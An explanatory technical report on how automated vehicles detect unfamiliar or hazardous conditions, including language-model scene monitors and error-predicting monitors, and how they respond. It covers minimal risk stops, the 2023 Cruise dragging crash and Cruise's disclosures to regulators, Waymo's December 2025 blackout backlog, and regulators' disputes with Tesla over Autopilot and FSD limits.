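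That experiment shows that disagreement with a simple second planner could be a useful alarm, although the experiment compared how the planners drove and did not use disagreement this way. The alarm would not show which planner was right, and seven of the sixteen textbook planners did not beat the learned one. It also would not help if perception had missed the parked car, because both planners would then have planned a path through it.

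### Asking a language model whether a scene is odd

A stop sign printed on a billboard looks like a real stop sign, so an unfamiliarity score based on appearance may stay low. A person knows that billboards do not direct traffic, and researchers have tried to use the general knowledge in language models to recognize such cases.

*Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023) used a language model to monitor a simulated car. An object detector described the camera images, and the language model judged twice a second whether anything in the description might cause unsafe behaviour. The scenes included billboards with stop signs, lorries carrying traffic lights, and an elephant in the next lane. Without the monitor, the signs and lights made the car stop in junctions and on the freeway. The paper compared the language model with a Mahalanobis score and with SCOD, a method that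 estimates the uncertainty of an object detector's predictions. A separate test measured how well each monitor identified the object detector's errors.

| Monitor | Odd scenes caught | False alarm rate | Detector errors caught | False alarm rate in the error test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 92% | 22% | 9% | 42% |
| SCOD | 30% | 7% | 80% | 46% |
| Mahalanobis | 48% | 21% | 39% | 55% |

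The language model and the Mahalanobis score had similar false alarm rates in the odd-scene test, but the language model caught nearly twice as many odd scenes. It was very poor at finding the object detector's errors because it received only the detector's description. If the detector missed a pedestrian, the description left the pedestrian out and nothing in it seemed odd. Given perfect descriptions, the language model caught all 50 odd scenes and its false alarm rate fell to 8%.

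Two details make the results look better than a driver would find them. An odd scene counted as caught if the monitor flagged it even once while it was visible, whereas every false alarm counted separately. The researchers also set the Mahalanobis threshold to give a 5% false alarm rate on ordinary trips, but on trips that included an odd object, the rate rose to 37% while the object was out of view. A threshold chosen on one set of roads may therefore not give the same false alarm rate on another.

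Language models were also slow. In hardware tests by Sinha and colleagues, GPT-4 took an average of 19 seconds to reason about a scene, during which a car at 50 km/h would travel about 260 metres. The researchers therefore used the fast similarity score to detect anomalies and the language model only to decide whether an anomaly was dangerous. On a set of air-taxi scenarios, GPT-4 recognised 89% of the dangerous anomalies and wrongly called for a fallback in 10% of the harmless ones.

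While waiting for the language model's answer, the vehicle followed a path that kept its escape routes open. In 500 simulated drone flights, this design always reached the emergency landing site the language model chose. A design that planned an escape only after detecting the danger succeeded in 15% of flights. The guarantee depends on the language model answering in time, and the simulation allowed 1.5 seconds.

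Vision-language models take the image directly, so they don't need a separate object detector. In *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?*, Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025) asked 32 of them whether real road images were anomalous. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate at 85%, but it missed 30% of the anomalies and took 25 seconds per image. Asking a model to describe the street, the signs, the moving objects and the weather separately before judging the scene helped, and for one version of Gemini it raised the share of anomalies caught from 62% to 90%. Stronger models have since replaced most of those tested.

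The researchers then trained a much smaller model on thousands of images, using labels that a larger model had drafted and people had corrected. The small model detected 90.8% of anomalies and classified 93.8% of all test images correctly. It took 0.08 seconds to produce a result, so speed is no longer a fundamental obstacle. According to the paper, anomalies of lighting and weather, such as fog, remained the hardest.

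Half of the test images were anomalous, a far higher share than on real roads. The published figures imply that the small model wrongly flagged about 3% of ordinary images. If only one image in a thousand were anomalous, a model with the same error rates would raise roughly 35 false alarms for each real one, and a passenger would have little reason to trust its alarms.

Runwal and colleagues tested a similar monitor on video from practice clips for the British driving-theory test. The model examined five-second windows and took about half a second for each. It flagged 51 of 66 hazardous windows, a recall of 77%, but also 84 of 180 normal ones, so its precision was 37.8%. The researchers set targets of at least 90% for recall and 80% for precision, and state that the system meets the precision target. They base this on a precision of 82.8% in a test on still images of road damage, but 79%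 of those images showed damage, so flagging every image would have given a precision of 79%.

One method of compressing the model to make it faster reduced the share of hazards it caught from 77% to 11%. Overall accuracy still rose from 60% to 69%, because the compressed model flagged very little. A model that flagged nothing would have been 73% accurate, so accuracy alone is a poor guide when most scenes are normal.

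*Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent monitor that checks whether the car responded correctly, rather than whether the scene looks unfamiliar. For example, a car should drive past a stop sign on a billboard without braking, but stop for a fire hose lying across its lane. The model uses 2.5 seconds of video, ending before the outcome, to predict whether the car should continue, slow, stop or wait. It then compares this prediction with what the car did.

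On 235 computer-generated clips, the method was right 83% of the time, compared with 74.5% when the same model classified the video directly. It caught 77% of the wrong actions instead of 54%, but its false alarm rate rose from 7% to 12%. A variant in which people had marked the moment of decision caught 65 of 70 needless reactions but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard, which are usually more dangerous. That variant also took 47 seconds for a typical clip, so for now the method is better suited to reviewing recordings than to use in a moving car.

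### What an error rate means on the road

At 10 frames a second, a monitor checks 36,000 frames an hour. A false alarm rate of 1% produces 360 false alarms an hour, or one every ten seconds. The 5% rate that researchers often use to set a threshold would produce 1,800. To raise only one false alarm in 100 hours, a monitor can be wrong on no more than one ordinary frame in 3.6 million.

To reduce false alarms, Runwal and colleagues propose requiring several alarms in a row. If errors in successive frames were independent, the chance of three in a row at a 1% rate would be 0.01³, or one in a million. A car would then have a false alarm about once every 28 hours, but a fleet of a thousand cars would still have about 36 an hour.

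Errors in successive frames are correlated. A tenth of a second later, the same odd shadow is still on the road, and a monitor that was wrong about it once will probably be wrong again. Suppose the overall false alarm rate is still 1% of frames, but each false alarm has a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame. False alarms then come in runs that average ten frames. There are 36 runs an hour, and 81% of them last at least three frames, so a rule that requires three flagged frames in a row now leaves about 29 false alarms an hour.

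| Rule | Relation between frames | False alarms an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Any flagged frame | Makes no difference to the count | 360 |
| Three flagged frames in a row | Independent | 0.04 |
| Three flagged frames in a row | 90% chance that a false alarm continues | 29 |

The 90% is an illustration, but developers can measure the real figure from recordings of ordinary driving. They could also wait longer or combine monitors that fail for different reasons. For example, a shadow that fools a camera does not affect a radar.

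Waiting for more frames to confirm an alarm delays the response, as it does with visibility readings, and can also make the monitor miss hazards. At 10 frames a second, two more frames take only 0.2 seconds, but a vision-language model that gives two answers a second needs another full second. If its misses were independent, a monitor that catches 77% of hazards in a single window would catch only 46% in all three windows of a given sequence. The monitor gets further chances to detect a hazard that stays in view, but not a child who runs out from behind a van.

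How much a false alarm matters depends on how the car responds. If the car only saves a recording for engineers, 29 false alarms an hour may be acceptable. If it slows down a little, passengers will notice. If it stops on a motorway, one false alarm a day could be too many.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

A network may read a speed limit correctly through unfamiliar snow or fail on familiar input, like the traffic-sign detector that never learned one of its training signs. Safety depends on the network's output, so even a perfect detector of unfamiliar input will reject some good outputs and accept some bad ones. Sinha and colleagues make a related point about whole scenes, where many unusual things beside the road are harmless.

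One reply is to build monitors that predict the network's errors directly. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* calls an input on which the network fails "out of model scope". It classifies any monitor that uses the network's outputs or internal features as a detector of such inputs. This includes the four scores above, although researchers usually describe them as OOD detectors. An alarm from one of these scores may mean that the input is unfamiliar or that the network has misread a familiar one. On this view, engineers should test a score by comparing its alarms with the network's mistakes instead of with a list of unfamiliar images.

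The same paper, from April 2026, compares the approaches on an aircraft-landing task in which a network had to find the runway in a picture. The test used 2,212 computer-generated images of 79 runways that the network had not seen before. The researchers required a close match between the predicted and the true position of the runway, and by that standard the network was wrong on 20.2% of the images. They tried three monitors:

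- The ODD monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the permitted approach.
- The OOD monitor checked the brightness, colour saturation, entropy and number of edges in the image against the training images.
- The error-predicting monitor used values from inside the network. The researchers had recorded the ranges of these values for correct detections, and the monitor rejected any detection outside them.

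| Monitor | Wrong outputs rejected | Wrong outputs accepted | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Error-predicting | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

The percentages above are shares of the full set of images. The monitors caught similar numbers of errors, but the error-predicting one rejected fewer than half as many correct outputs as either of the others. About 38% of its rejections were of wrong outputs, compared with 21% for the OOD monitor and 22% for the ODD monitor. Rejecting images at random would have given 20%, because the network was wrong on 20% of the images. On these images, then, knowing that an input was unfamiliar barely helped predict whether the network was wrong. The ODD monitor is still worth having, because an aircraft outside its permitted approach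 should not rely on the system even if the network finds the runway.

The result changed when the researchers added fog, blur, noise or extra brightness to the images. In the heaviest fog, the network was wrong on 29.3% of the images. The OOD monitor caught nearly all of those errors, and the error-predicting monitor caught just over a quarter. But the OOD monitor did this by rejecting almost every image. The images it rejected even though the network was right made up 66.6% of the total. With the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of the images, and the error-predicting monitor caught only about one error in seventeen.

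An error-predicting monitor depends on the network it is meant to check, so noise that disturbs the network's internal values also disturbs the evidence the monitor uses. This is a strong reason to keep a simple check on the image itself, even though that check is crude. The researchers recommend running the ODD and OOD monitors first and using the error-predicting monitor on the images that remain. They add that rejecting many abnormal images is tolerable if such images are rare. Fog is common on some roads, so a car's manufacturer might have to decide for each kind of abnormality whether rejecting those images is tolerable.

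Using all three monitors halved the errors that got through but also rejected 39% of the images the network had got right, which the researchers consider too many for a safety-critical system. They used one very simple OOD monitor, so a better one might let few errors through while rejecting fewer of those images.

The figures do not transfer directly to cars. Each landing image contained one runway, and a single mistake made the whole image count as wrong. A street scene may contain fifty objects, and missing a parked car behind a barrier matters much less than missing a cyclist in the lane. Developers have to decide which errors should count before they can train or test an error-predicting monitor for a car.

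## What does a vehicle do after it detects a problem, and can that response fail?

Detecting a problem helps only if the vehicle can then do something safer than carry on as before. It may continue within tighter limits, ask a person in the car to take over, ask remote staff for advice, stop in its lane, or pull over. Each of these responses depends on something that can fail, such as a sensor, a driver's attention or a radio link.

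### The choices

Continuing to drive disrupts the trip least. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), an interim industry paper, explains that a car with backup systems may be able to finish its trip after a fault, perhaps at a lower speed or only on certain roads. Colwell's restricted operational domain is one way to set those limits. A car that has lost one of its two power supplies, for example, can still drive normally but has no backup left. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, found no European rule on how to handle such a partial failure.

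A driver may respond to a Level 3 car's takeover request in time but still not be ready to drive, for instance by grabbing the wheel before looking at the road. In September 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed changes to the new UN texts to address this, according to summaries on GlobalAutoRegs. The ADS would give up control gradually as the driver took it, and could take some back if the car began responding unsafely. If the driver was not suitably engaged when the time ran out, the ADS would end the handover and stop the car.

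Remote assistance leaves the driving to the vehicle, but the operator's job is still difficult. Kröger and Brettin, who studied privately owned cars, write that once a car has stopped, the operator must understand the situation inside and around it, establish that the cause of the stop has gone, and then approve a manoeuvre or devise another. The operator may have had little to do for hours before the request, may have other vehicles to attend to, and may lack some of the data. Kröger and Brettin consider errors rather likely, though they expect fewer as operators gain experience.

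If nobody can help in time, the vehicle has to stop. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium divides stops into "park vehicle", where the car leaves the driving lane first, and "stop-in-path", where it brakes in its lane or along its present path. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems — Minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) for automated driving* (2024) classifies stops more finely. Its two simplest types are a straight stop and an in-lane stop, and only the in-lane stop requires the car to follow the curve of the road.

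### Why the least risky choice varies

Parking out of traffic is usually better than stopping in a lane, and the consortium prefers it. A following driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react to a stationary car and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 147 m to stop from 130 km/h, but only about 25 m from 40 km/h. A car that stops in a motorway lane therefore depends on every driver behind seeing it from far away. On a slow city street, the same stop may cause little more than a queue.

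Pulling over demands more of the car, however, because it has to steer, keep some power and check that the space beside it is clear. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* gives two examples. A car on a major road with a minor sensor fault may move to the hard shoulder, slow gently and switch on its hazard lights. For a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar, the right response may be to stop at once, because it cannot properly detect what is ahead.

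Traffic can also keep a car from reaching a better place to stop. In one of the consortium's examples, a car loses its main power supply in stop-and-go traffic and may exhaust its reserve before it reaches the side of the road. A broken axle, a flooded road or a sudden white-out can also force a car to stop in its lane. The consortium therefore wants vehicles to remain able to make a controlled stop at every point in the ODD, even while they are attempting a better option. It also wants them to stay stationary afterwards without relying on electrical power. It did not specify how long a car should keep trying to park before it stops where it is.

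### The dispute over "minimal risk condition"

A stop can meet J3016's definition of a minimal risk condition and still leave a high risk of a crash. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* argues against using the word "minimal" when a vehicle stops without analysing its surroundings. Such a stop may end in a minimal risk condition by chance, but so may any other manoeuvre. In earlier work that Kröger and Brettin cite, whether a stop is acceptable depends on how often vehicles make such stops, how dangerous the stopped position is, and how easily someone can resolve the situation.

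In an essay published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith makes a different objection, that J3016's definition of a minimal risk condition is circular. The standard lets the condition vary with the system's own failures. If a poorly designed system can only stop in its lane, then stopping in its lane becomes its minimal risk condition, and it always achieves it. Reliably achieving a minimal risk condition separates Level 4 from Level 3, so almost any system that can brake to a halt would qualify as Level 4.

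Smith would split the term in two. The "attainable" condition is the best the ADS can manage in its present state. The "expected" condition is what it should manage given the road and the rest of the vehicle, ignoring any defects in the ADS itself. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, or a blizzard blocks a narrow road, both conditions may be a stop in the lane, because no driver could do better. But if a collision with a deer destroys the sensors that the ADS needs to check its path to the shoulder, it can attain only a stop in the lane, while the expected condition is still a stop on the shoulder. Smith would count this as a failure, though not necessarily one that deserves blame.

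The proposal requires distinguishing the ADS from the rest of the vehicle, which Smith admits is hard. A brake actuator, for example, could belong to either. Still, the proposal would prevent a company from lowering the standard its vehicle must meet by leaving out a backup.

### Stops in the 2026 UN guidance

The UN's term, "mitigated risk condition", does not imply that the risk is as low as possible. According to a proposed passage for the guidance document, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the UN texts specify when a vehicle must reach this condition, but not how it must do so or where it must end up. The passage describes a vehicle that has fully stopped with its parking brake on and possibly its hazard lights. Its examples of stopping places are the lane, the shoulder, somewhere beyond the motorway exit, and the nearest parking spot.

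SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposes that a feature exiting its ODD must aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules, whether or not it relies on a fallback user. SAE wanted to correct draft wording that implied a lower standard for features without such a user. Another proposal on GlobalAutoRegs recommended omitting an explanation of the regulation's fallback clause, because the drafting group had not fully explored how features with and without a fallback user would differ.

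The word "aim" allows for cases like the broken axle, but it also makes failure hard to identify. In a separate proposal, SAE pointed out that the regulation does not define an unsafe stopping place or require manufacturers to report when a vehicle reaches a mitigated risk condition in one (summarized by GlobalAutoRegs). If a car left its ODD and stopped just past a blind bend without being hit, the stop could therefore count as a successful fallback in the manufacturer's reports.

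### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was waiting at a red light in San Francisco beside a Nissan with a human driver. The light turned green and both cars moved off. A pedestrian was crossing on the far side of the junction against the signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

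Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes of what followed. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) assembled this sequence mainly from Exponent's report, with times measured from the Cruise car's first contact with the pedestrian.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 s | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it |
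| −0.25 s | The Cruise car's software commands braking and steering |
| 0 s | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 s | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The car stops |
| 1.83 s | The car starts to move again, with her underneath |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect and see that it is already pulling over |
| 5.8 s | Wheel slip triggers a degraded mode, which slows the car |
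| 8.8 s | The car comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet |

Cruise described the first impact as unavoidable. According to Koopman, Exponent's analysis showed that the car would not have hit the pedestrian if it had braked the moment she entered the lane. The software issued its command about half a second later, when the car had covered roughly two-thirds of the distance to her. Exponent thought a human driver could not have reacted so quickly, so whether the impact was avoidable depends on whether the car is compared with a careful person or a machine with faster reactions.

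The second movement was a fallback. According to Cruise's summary of Exponent's findings, the system misclassified the collision as a side impact, so it tried to pull over to the outermost lane when it should have made an emergency stop. The car was already in that lane, but the system did not recognise this because of an error in its map data. Exponent considered the misclassification the main reason for the pullover and the map error a contributing factor.

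The system misclassified the collision because it judged the type of impact partly from where it had tracked the pedestrian just before contact. That tracking was intermittent after the Nissan struck her, and the automated car's body hid much of the area near the bumper from its lidar. After the impact, a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The system briefly detected them but did not classify or track them.

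The car might have dragged the trapped woman as far as 100 feet. It stopped sooner because her body resisted its motion, a front wheel spun, and the software treated the slip as a sign that the car could no longer move accurately. This traction check limited her injuries even though the system never detected that someone was trapped.

Exponent identified no hardware or software fault, and Koopman found no mention of environmental factors as a contributing cause. Checks on weather, road type or component health would probably not have prevented the pullover. The software carried out the response planned for a different kind of collision. In NHTSA's summary of the resulting recall, Cruise acknowledged that its collision detection could make a car try to pull over when it should stay stopped.

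Koopman argues that after a collision a vehicle should not move until it has located every vulnerable road user, including anyone underneath it, and that it should wait briefly for remote staff. In this case the staff connected within five seconds, so the wait could have been short. Koopman speculates that criticism of earlier Cruise cars for blocking streets may have encouraged a design that cleared the lane quickly. But a rule that keeps cars still after every minor bump will also leave some of them blocking ambulances.

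Proposed UN guidance on driverless features, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would allow an exception when someone needs to move a vehicle after a collision before anyone can verify the operational state of its ADS. Checking that state would not be enough in a case like Cruise's, where the components were working but the system's model of the scene was wrong.

### What Cruise told the authorities

Cruise also hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators. The firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, found that company leaders knew about the dragging by the morning of 3 October. More than 100 employees knew before that day's meetings with the mayor's office, NHTSA, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and other officials.

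Cruise planned to play a 45-second video and let the "video speak for itself". Nobody pointed out the pullover or the dragging in the first meetings with the mayor's office, NHTSA and the DMV, and internet problems probably kept officials in three meetings from seeing the video clearly or completely. San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments saw all of it, and Cruise employees said they discussed the dragging with those departments. NHTSA received a copy within hours of its meeting. Employees also said the Public Utilities Commission declined an offer to watch the video.

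According to Koopman's account of the Quinn Emanuel report, Cruise's one-day and ten-day reports to NHTSA both omitted the dragging, which is harder to attribute to a bad connection. A paralegal had drafted them with little oversight, but the deputy general counsel and the communications director had approved a draft of the first report's narrative that left out the dragging. Cruise first included the dragging in its 30-day report in November, when it also recalled 950 vehicles.

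Journalists saw a shorter clip that left out the dragging. When Cruise issued its first press statement, its employees did not yet know what had happened after the impact, though the remote contractors in Arizona had watched part of it live. The company did not correct the statement once it knew. Quinn Emanuel attributed this to a fixation on showing that the Nissan, not the Cruise car, had caused the accident.

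The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, stating that Cruise had not disclosed the second movement and that the DMV had learned of it from another agency. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead. It blamed poor leadership, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, and said Cruise had brought the suspension on itself.

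That conclusion about intent comes from an internal review by Quinn Emanuel, whose clients were Cruise and General Motors. The firm interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors but none of the officials who felt misled, and a forensic review could not determine which video the DMV had seen. Smith (2024) adds that the report contains nothing about General Motors' internal discussions. The omissions are much better documented than the reasons for them, because Cruise's leaders acknowledged that they had not explained the dragging at the first meetings.

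### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

Koopman's remedy of waiting for a person works when one car needs help, but on 20 December 2025 many cars needed help at once. eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025) describes how a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled hundreds of traffic signals. Torres (2025) reported that social media videos showed several of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

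Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But the cars sometimes asked remote staff to confirm their choice before proceeding. Waymo had introduced these checks early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and the delays added to the existing congestion.

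Waymo does not give the number of requests or staff, but invented figures show how such a backlog grows. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars and each asks for help once every two hours of driving. That produces about 8 requests a minute, and a team that can answer 20 a minute has plenty to spare. In a power cut, each car might ask once every 20 minutes, which produces 50 a minute. Cars that are waiting send no new requests, so the backlog stops growing when the remaining cars send only as many as the team can answer. With n cars waiting:

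(1,000 − n) / 20 = 20, so n = 600

Six hundred cars would then be stationary, each waiting about half an hour, even though the team is no slower and no car has broken down.

The ordinary margin was large only because cars usually need help at different times, for unrelated reasons. A power cut makes many cars need help at once, for the same reason. Conditions on real streets could be worse than calculated, because a car that has received its answer may be stuck behind one that hasn't. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith notes that images from that day show robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, and argues that staff may need to free particular cars first instead of treating each request separately.

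Before Waymo published its explanation, Smith had considered several possibilities. The power cut might have disabled wireless communications, the cars might have rejected the advice they received, or the system for sorting and assigning requests might have worked poorly when they exceeded capacity. Waymo's account supports the idea that requests exceeded capacity, but it doesn't show whether better sorting would have helped. Smith also classifies a Waymo car as Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while waiting for advice. If it merely pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, Smith thinks Level 3 is arguably the better label.

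As the power cut continued, city officials urged residents to stay off the streets. Waymo paused its service in the area, directed its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in waves. It then began a software update that gives cars information about regional power cuts so they can cross dark junctions more decisively. In the invented fleet, if each car sent a request once an hour instead of every 20 minutes, demand would fall to about 17 requests a minute and the backlog would clear.

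Fewer requests also mean fewer human checks. That matters little if staff nearly always agreed with the car, but the update removes a useful safeguard if they sometimes stopped it from pulling out in front of a driver who was ignoring the dark signal. Waymo has not published how often its staff overruled the cars, so it is unclear which is true.

Officials had received advice to prepare for this kind of event. Smith points out that in late 2024 an advisory committee to the US Department of Transportation, since disbanded, recommended emergency plans and an analysis of the resilience of transport systems. Smith and Matt Wansley had also called for planning that covered lost communications and overwhelmed remote assistants.

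### When the fallback shares a cause with the problem

A fallback relies on its own assumptions about operating conditions. Cruise's pullover depended on the system having classified the collision correctly and on nobody being under the car. Waymo's confirmation checks depended on staff having time to answer. Engineers who check such assumptions separately can still miss an event that both makes the fallback necessary and violates its assumptions.

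The probability that a car both needs help and cannot get it is

P(needs help and gets none) = P(needs help) × P(gets none | needs help)

How often a car needs help and can't get it depends on how often staff are unavailable when it needs them. Suppose a car needs help in 1% of its hours on the road and staff are unavailable 1% of the time. If the two are independent, the car will go without help in one hour in 10,000. But if most requests come during city-wide emergencies, staff could be unavailable for far more than 1% of them, which an average over ordinary days would not show.

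The same problem can arise without a power cut. Kröger and Brettin list a long interruption of the radio connection as one reason for a car to stop, but a remote operator needs that connection to get it moving again. Dense fog can end automated driving and also hide the shoulder that the car needs to reach. In Cruise's crash, the pedestrian's position close to the bumper contributed to both the wrong classification and the failure to find her afterwards.

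A vehicle that stopped by itself may still need a person before it can resume driving. EU rules allow a fully automated vehicle to move off only after its own checks, an operator, or both confirm that the cause of the stop is gone. Kröger and Brettin report that the ISO standard on these manoeuvres always requires human interaction before the vehicle resumes. Under Swiss rules, if the system cannot drive away by itself, only a driver at the scene may move the vehicle. Parking a whole fleet to relieve overloaded staff therefore creates another queue later, as the cars wait to be released. At 20 cars a minute, the hypothetical team would need 50 minutes to release all 1,000, if none needed a tow.

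## Who keeps a driver-assistance system within its limits?

In a Level 2 car, the driver is responsible for noticing an ODD exit and for the fallback. US safety agencies and Tesla have argued for years about how much of that work the car should share. They first argued about types of road, which a car can look up on a map, and now argue about glare, fog and dust, which it has to detect as they appear.

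### Autopilot on roads with cross traffic

Autopilot, Tesla's older Level 2 system, combines adaptive cruise control with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. In May 2016 a Tesla using Autopilot hit an articulated lorry near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The road was divided but had occasional junctions. According to Claims Journal's *NTSB Says Tesla Automation Contributed to 2016 Fatal Florida Crash* (2017), Tesla had warned owners not to use Autopilot on such roads, but the software still allowed it at up to 90 mph.

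The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes and makes recommendations, but it cannot enforce them. After Williston, it asked Tesla and five other manufacturers to add safeguards that limit Level 2 systems to the conditions they were designed for. It also asked NHTSA, which can order recalls, to develop a way to verify those safeguards. NHTSA had already closed its first investigation of Autopilot in January 2017 without identifying a defect trend.

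A similar crash followed in March 2019 in Delray Beach, Florida. A lorry pulled out of a farm's driveway and crossed the path of a Tesla Model 3 travelling at 69 mph, killing the car's driver. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* reports that 34 side roads and driveways joined the highway within five miles. Tesla's owner's manual described Autopilot as designed for limited-access highways without cross traffic, and not for bad weather with poor visibility. The software did not check the type of road, so it worked on any road with adequate lane markings.

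The driver had switched on Autosteer 9.9 seconds before the impact, and for the last 7.7 seconds the car detected no hands on the wheel. At that speed, the first warning would have come after about 25 seconds without hands detected, roughly 17 seconds after the crash. A check of the road type could have prevented Autosteer from switching on. The driver might still have used cruise control and failed to see the lorry, but he would have had to steer.

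Tesla rejected the idea behind the recommendation, telling the NTSB that ODD limits do not apply to Level 2 systems "because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment", and that an attentive driver can safely use Autopilot on divided and undivided roads. The NTSB answered in its *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021) that, under J3016, a Level 2 system has a limited ODD, and that current Level 2 systems can identify the road they are on and determine whether it is suitable.

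Tesla was wrong about whether the limits exist, but it had a point about who enforces them, because J3016 leaves that job to the driver at Level 2. The NTSB was therefore asking for more than the standard requires. Its case rests on evidence that people are poor at watching a machine that usually works. The Delray Beach findings support both sides to some extent. The NTSB said an attentive driver would have seen the lorry in time, and it named the lorry driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Tesla's failure to restrict Autopilot and NHTSA's failure to develop a way of verifying such restrictions as contributing factors.

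The other five manufacturers told the NTSB what they were doing or planning. Tesla did not officially respond, and by February 2021 the NTSB had rated its position unacceptable. In October 2021, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy wrote to Tesla chief executive Elon Musk to press for action, as PBS's *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate* (2021) reports.

### The Autopilot recall

NHTSA had told the NTSB that it had no plans to verify such safeguards and would act if it found a defect trend. The NTSB called this approach misguided because it meant waiting for problems to occur. In a recommendation that NHTSA (2020) quoted in its reply, the NTSB also asked the regulator to decide whether the ability to use Autopilot outside its ODD posed an unreasonable risk.

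NHTSA opened a new investigation in August 2021 and reviewed 956 crashes, according to The Washington Times (2024). NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) records that Tesla filed a recall on 12 December 2023 covering every model equipped with any version of Autopilot. Tesla accepted in the filing that the system's controls might be insufficient in some circumstances.

When NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation in April 2024, it described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. The agency had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role. Designers are partly responsible for misuse they can foresee, a position NHTSA's enforcement guidance had taken since 2016. Under that guidance, a system may pose an unreasonable risk if it lets drivers give up control but does not account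 for the possibility that a distracted driver will have to take it back.

The remedy was a software update. Teslarati's *Tesla Autopilot investigation closed recall query opened* lists more prominent alerts, extra checks when a driver uses Autosteer away from controlled-access highways or near traffic signals, and suspension of the feature for drivers who repeatedly fail to pay attention. The extra checks would be unnecessary if the update had confined Autosteer to those highways, so Tesla strengthened supervision of drivers but still let them choose where to use the feature. NHTSA immediately opened another inquiry into whether the update was enough.

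Restricting the roads where Autopilot can be used would not prevent every crash involving it. In Texas, a Model 3 driver crashed into a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the NTSB found the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode Autopilot.

### Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust

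Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also drives on city streets, but it is still Level 2. Tesla has renamed it Tesla Assisted Driving, according to Dagens PS's *Teslas robottaxi under lupp*. Because drivers can use it on most roads, its most important limits concern visibility, and the system cannot enforce those with a map.

In mid-2021 Tesla began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone. At the same time it introduced a degradation detector, software meant to recognise when the cameras can no longer perceive the road well enough. This detector is a runtime monitor, although Level 2 does not require one and UN Regulation No. 171 accepts that driver-assistance systems may fail to detect some conditions.

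NHTSA opened investigation PE24031 in 2024 after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2024). In one of them, in November 2023, a Tesla killed a pedestrian. On 18 March 2026, NHTSA closed that stage of the investigation and opened an engineering analysis, EA26002. The agency must conduct an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall (Chakraborty, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*, 2026).

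| | October 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles, estimated | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |
| Crashes | 4 | 9, with 6 more incidents to analyse |
| Deaths | 1 | 1 |
| Alleged problem | Controls do not react appropriately to reduced visibility | Detector does not recognise degraded vision and warn the driver appropriately |

The new wording in the last row narrows the case, because a car that drives badly in fog but warns its driver in time would not have the alleged defect. This fits a Level 2 system, but it also holds Tesla to a duty to warn the driver, which J3016 does not impose at that level.

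NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) summarizes the first stage of the agency's investigation. It reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of these FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

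The two failures may have a common cause. If glare hides the car ahead from the cameras, the detector has to recognise the glare from the same images. It could succeed, since a washed-out picture is evidence of glare, but there is no other sensor to detect an object that the cameras have missed.

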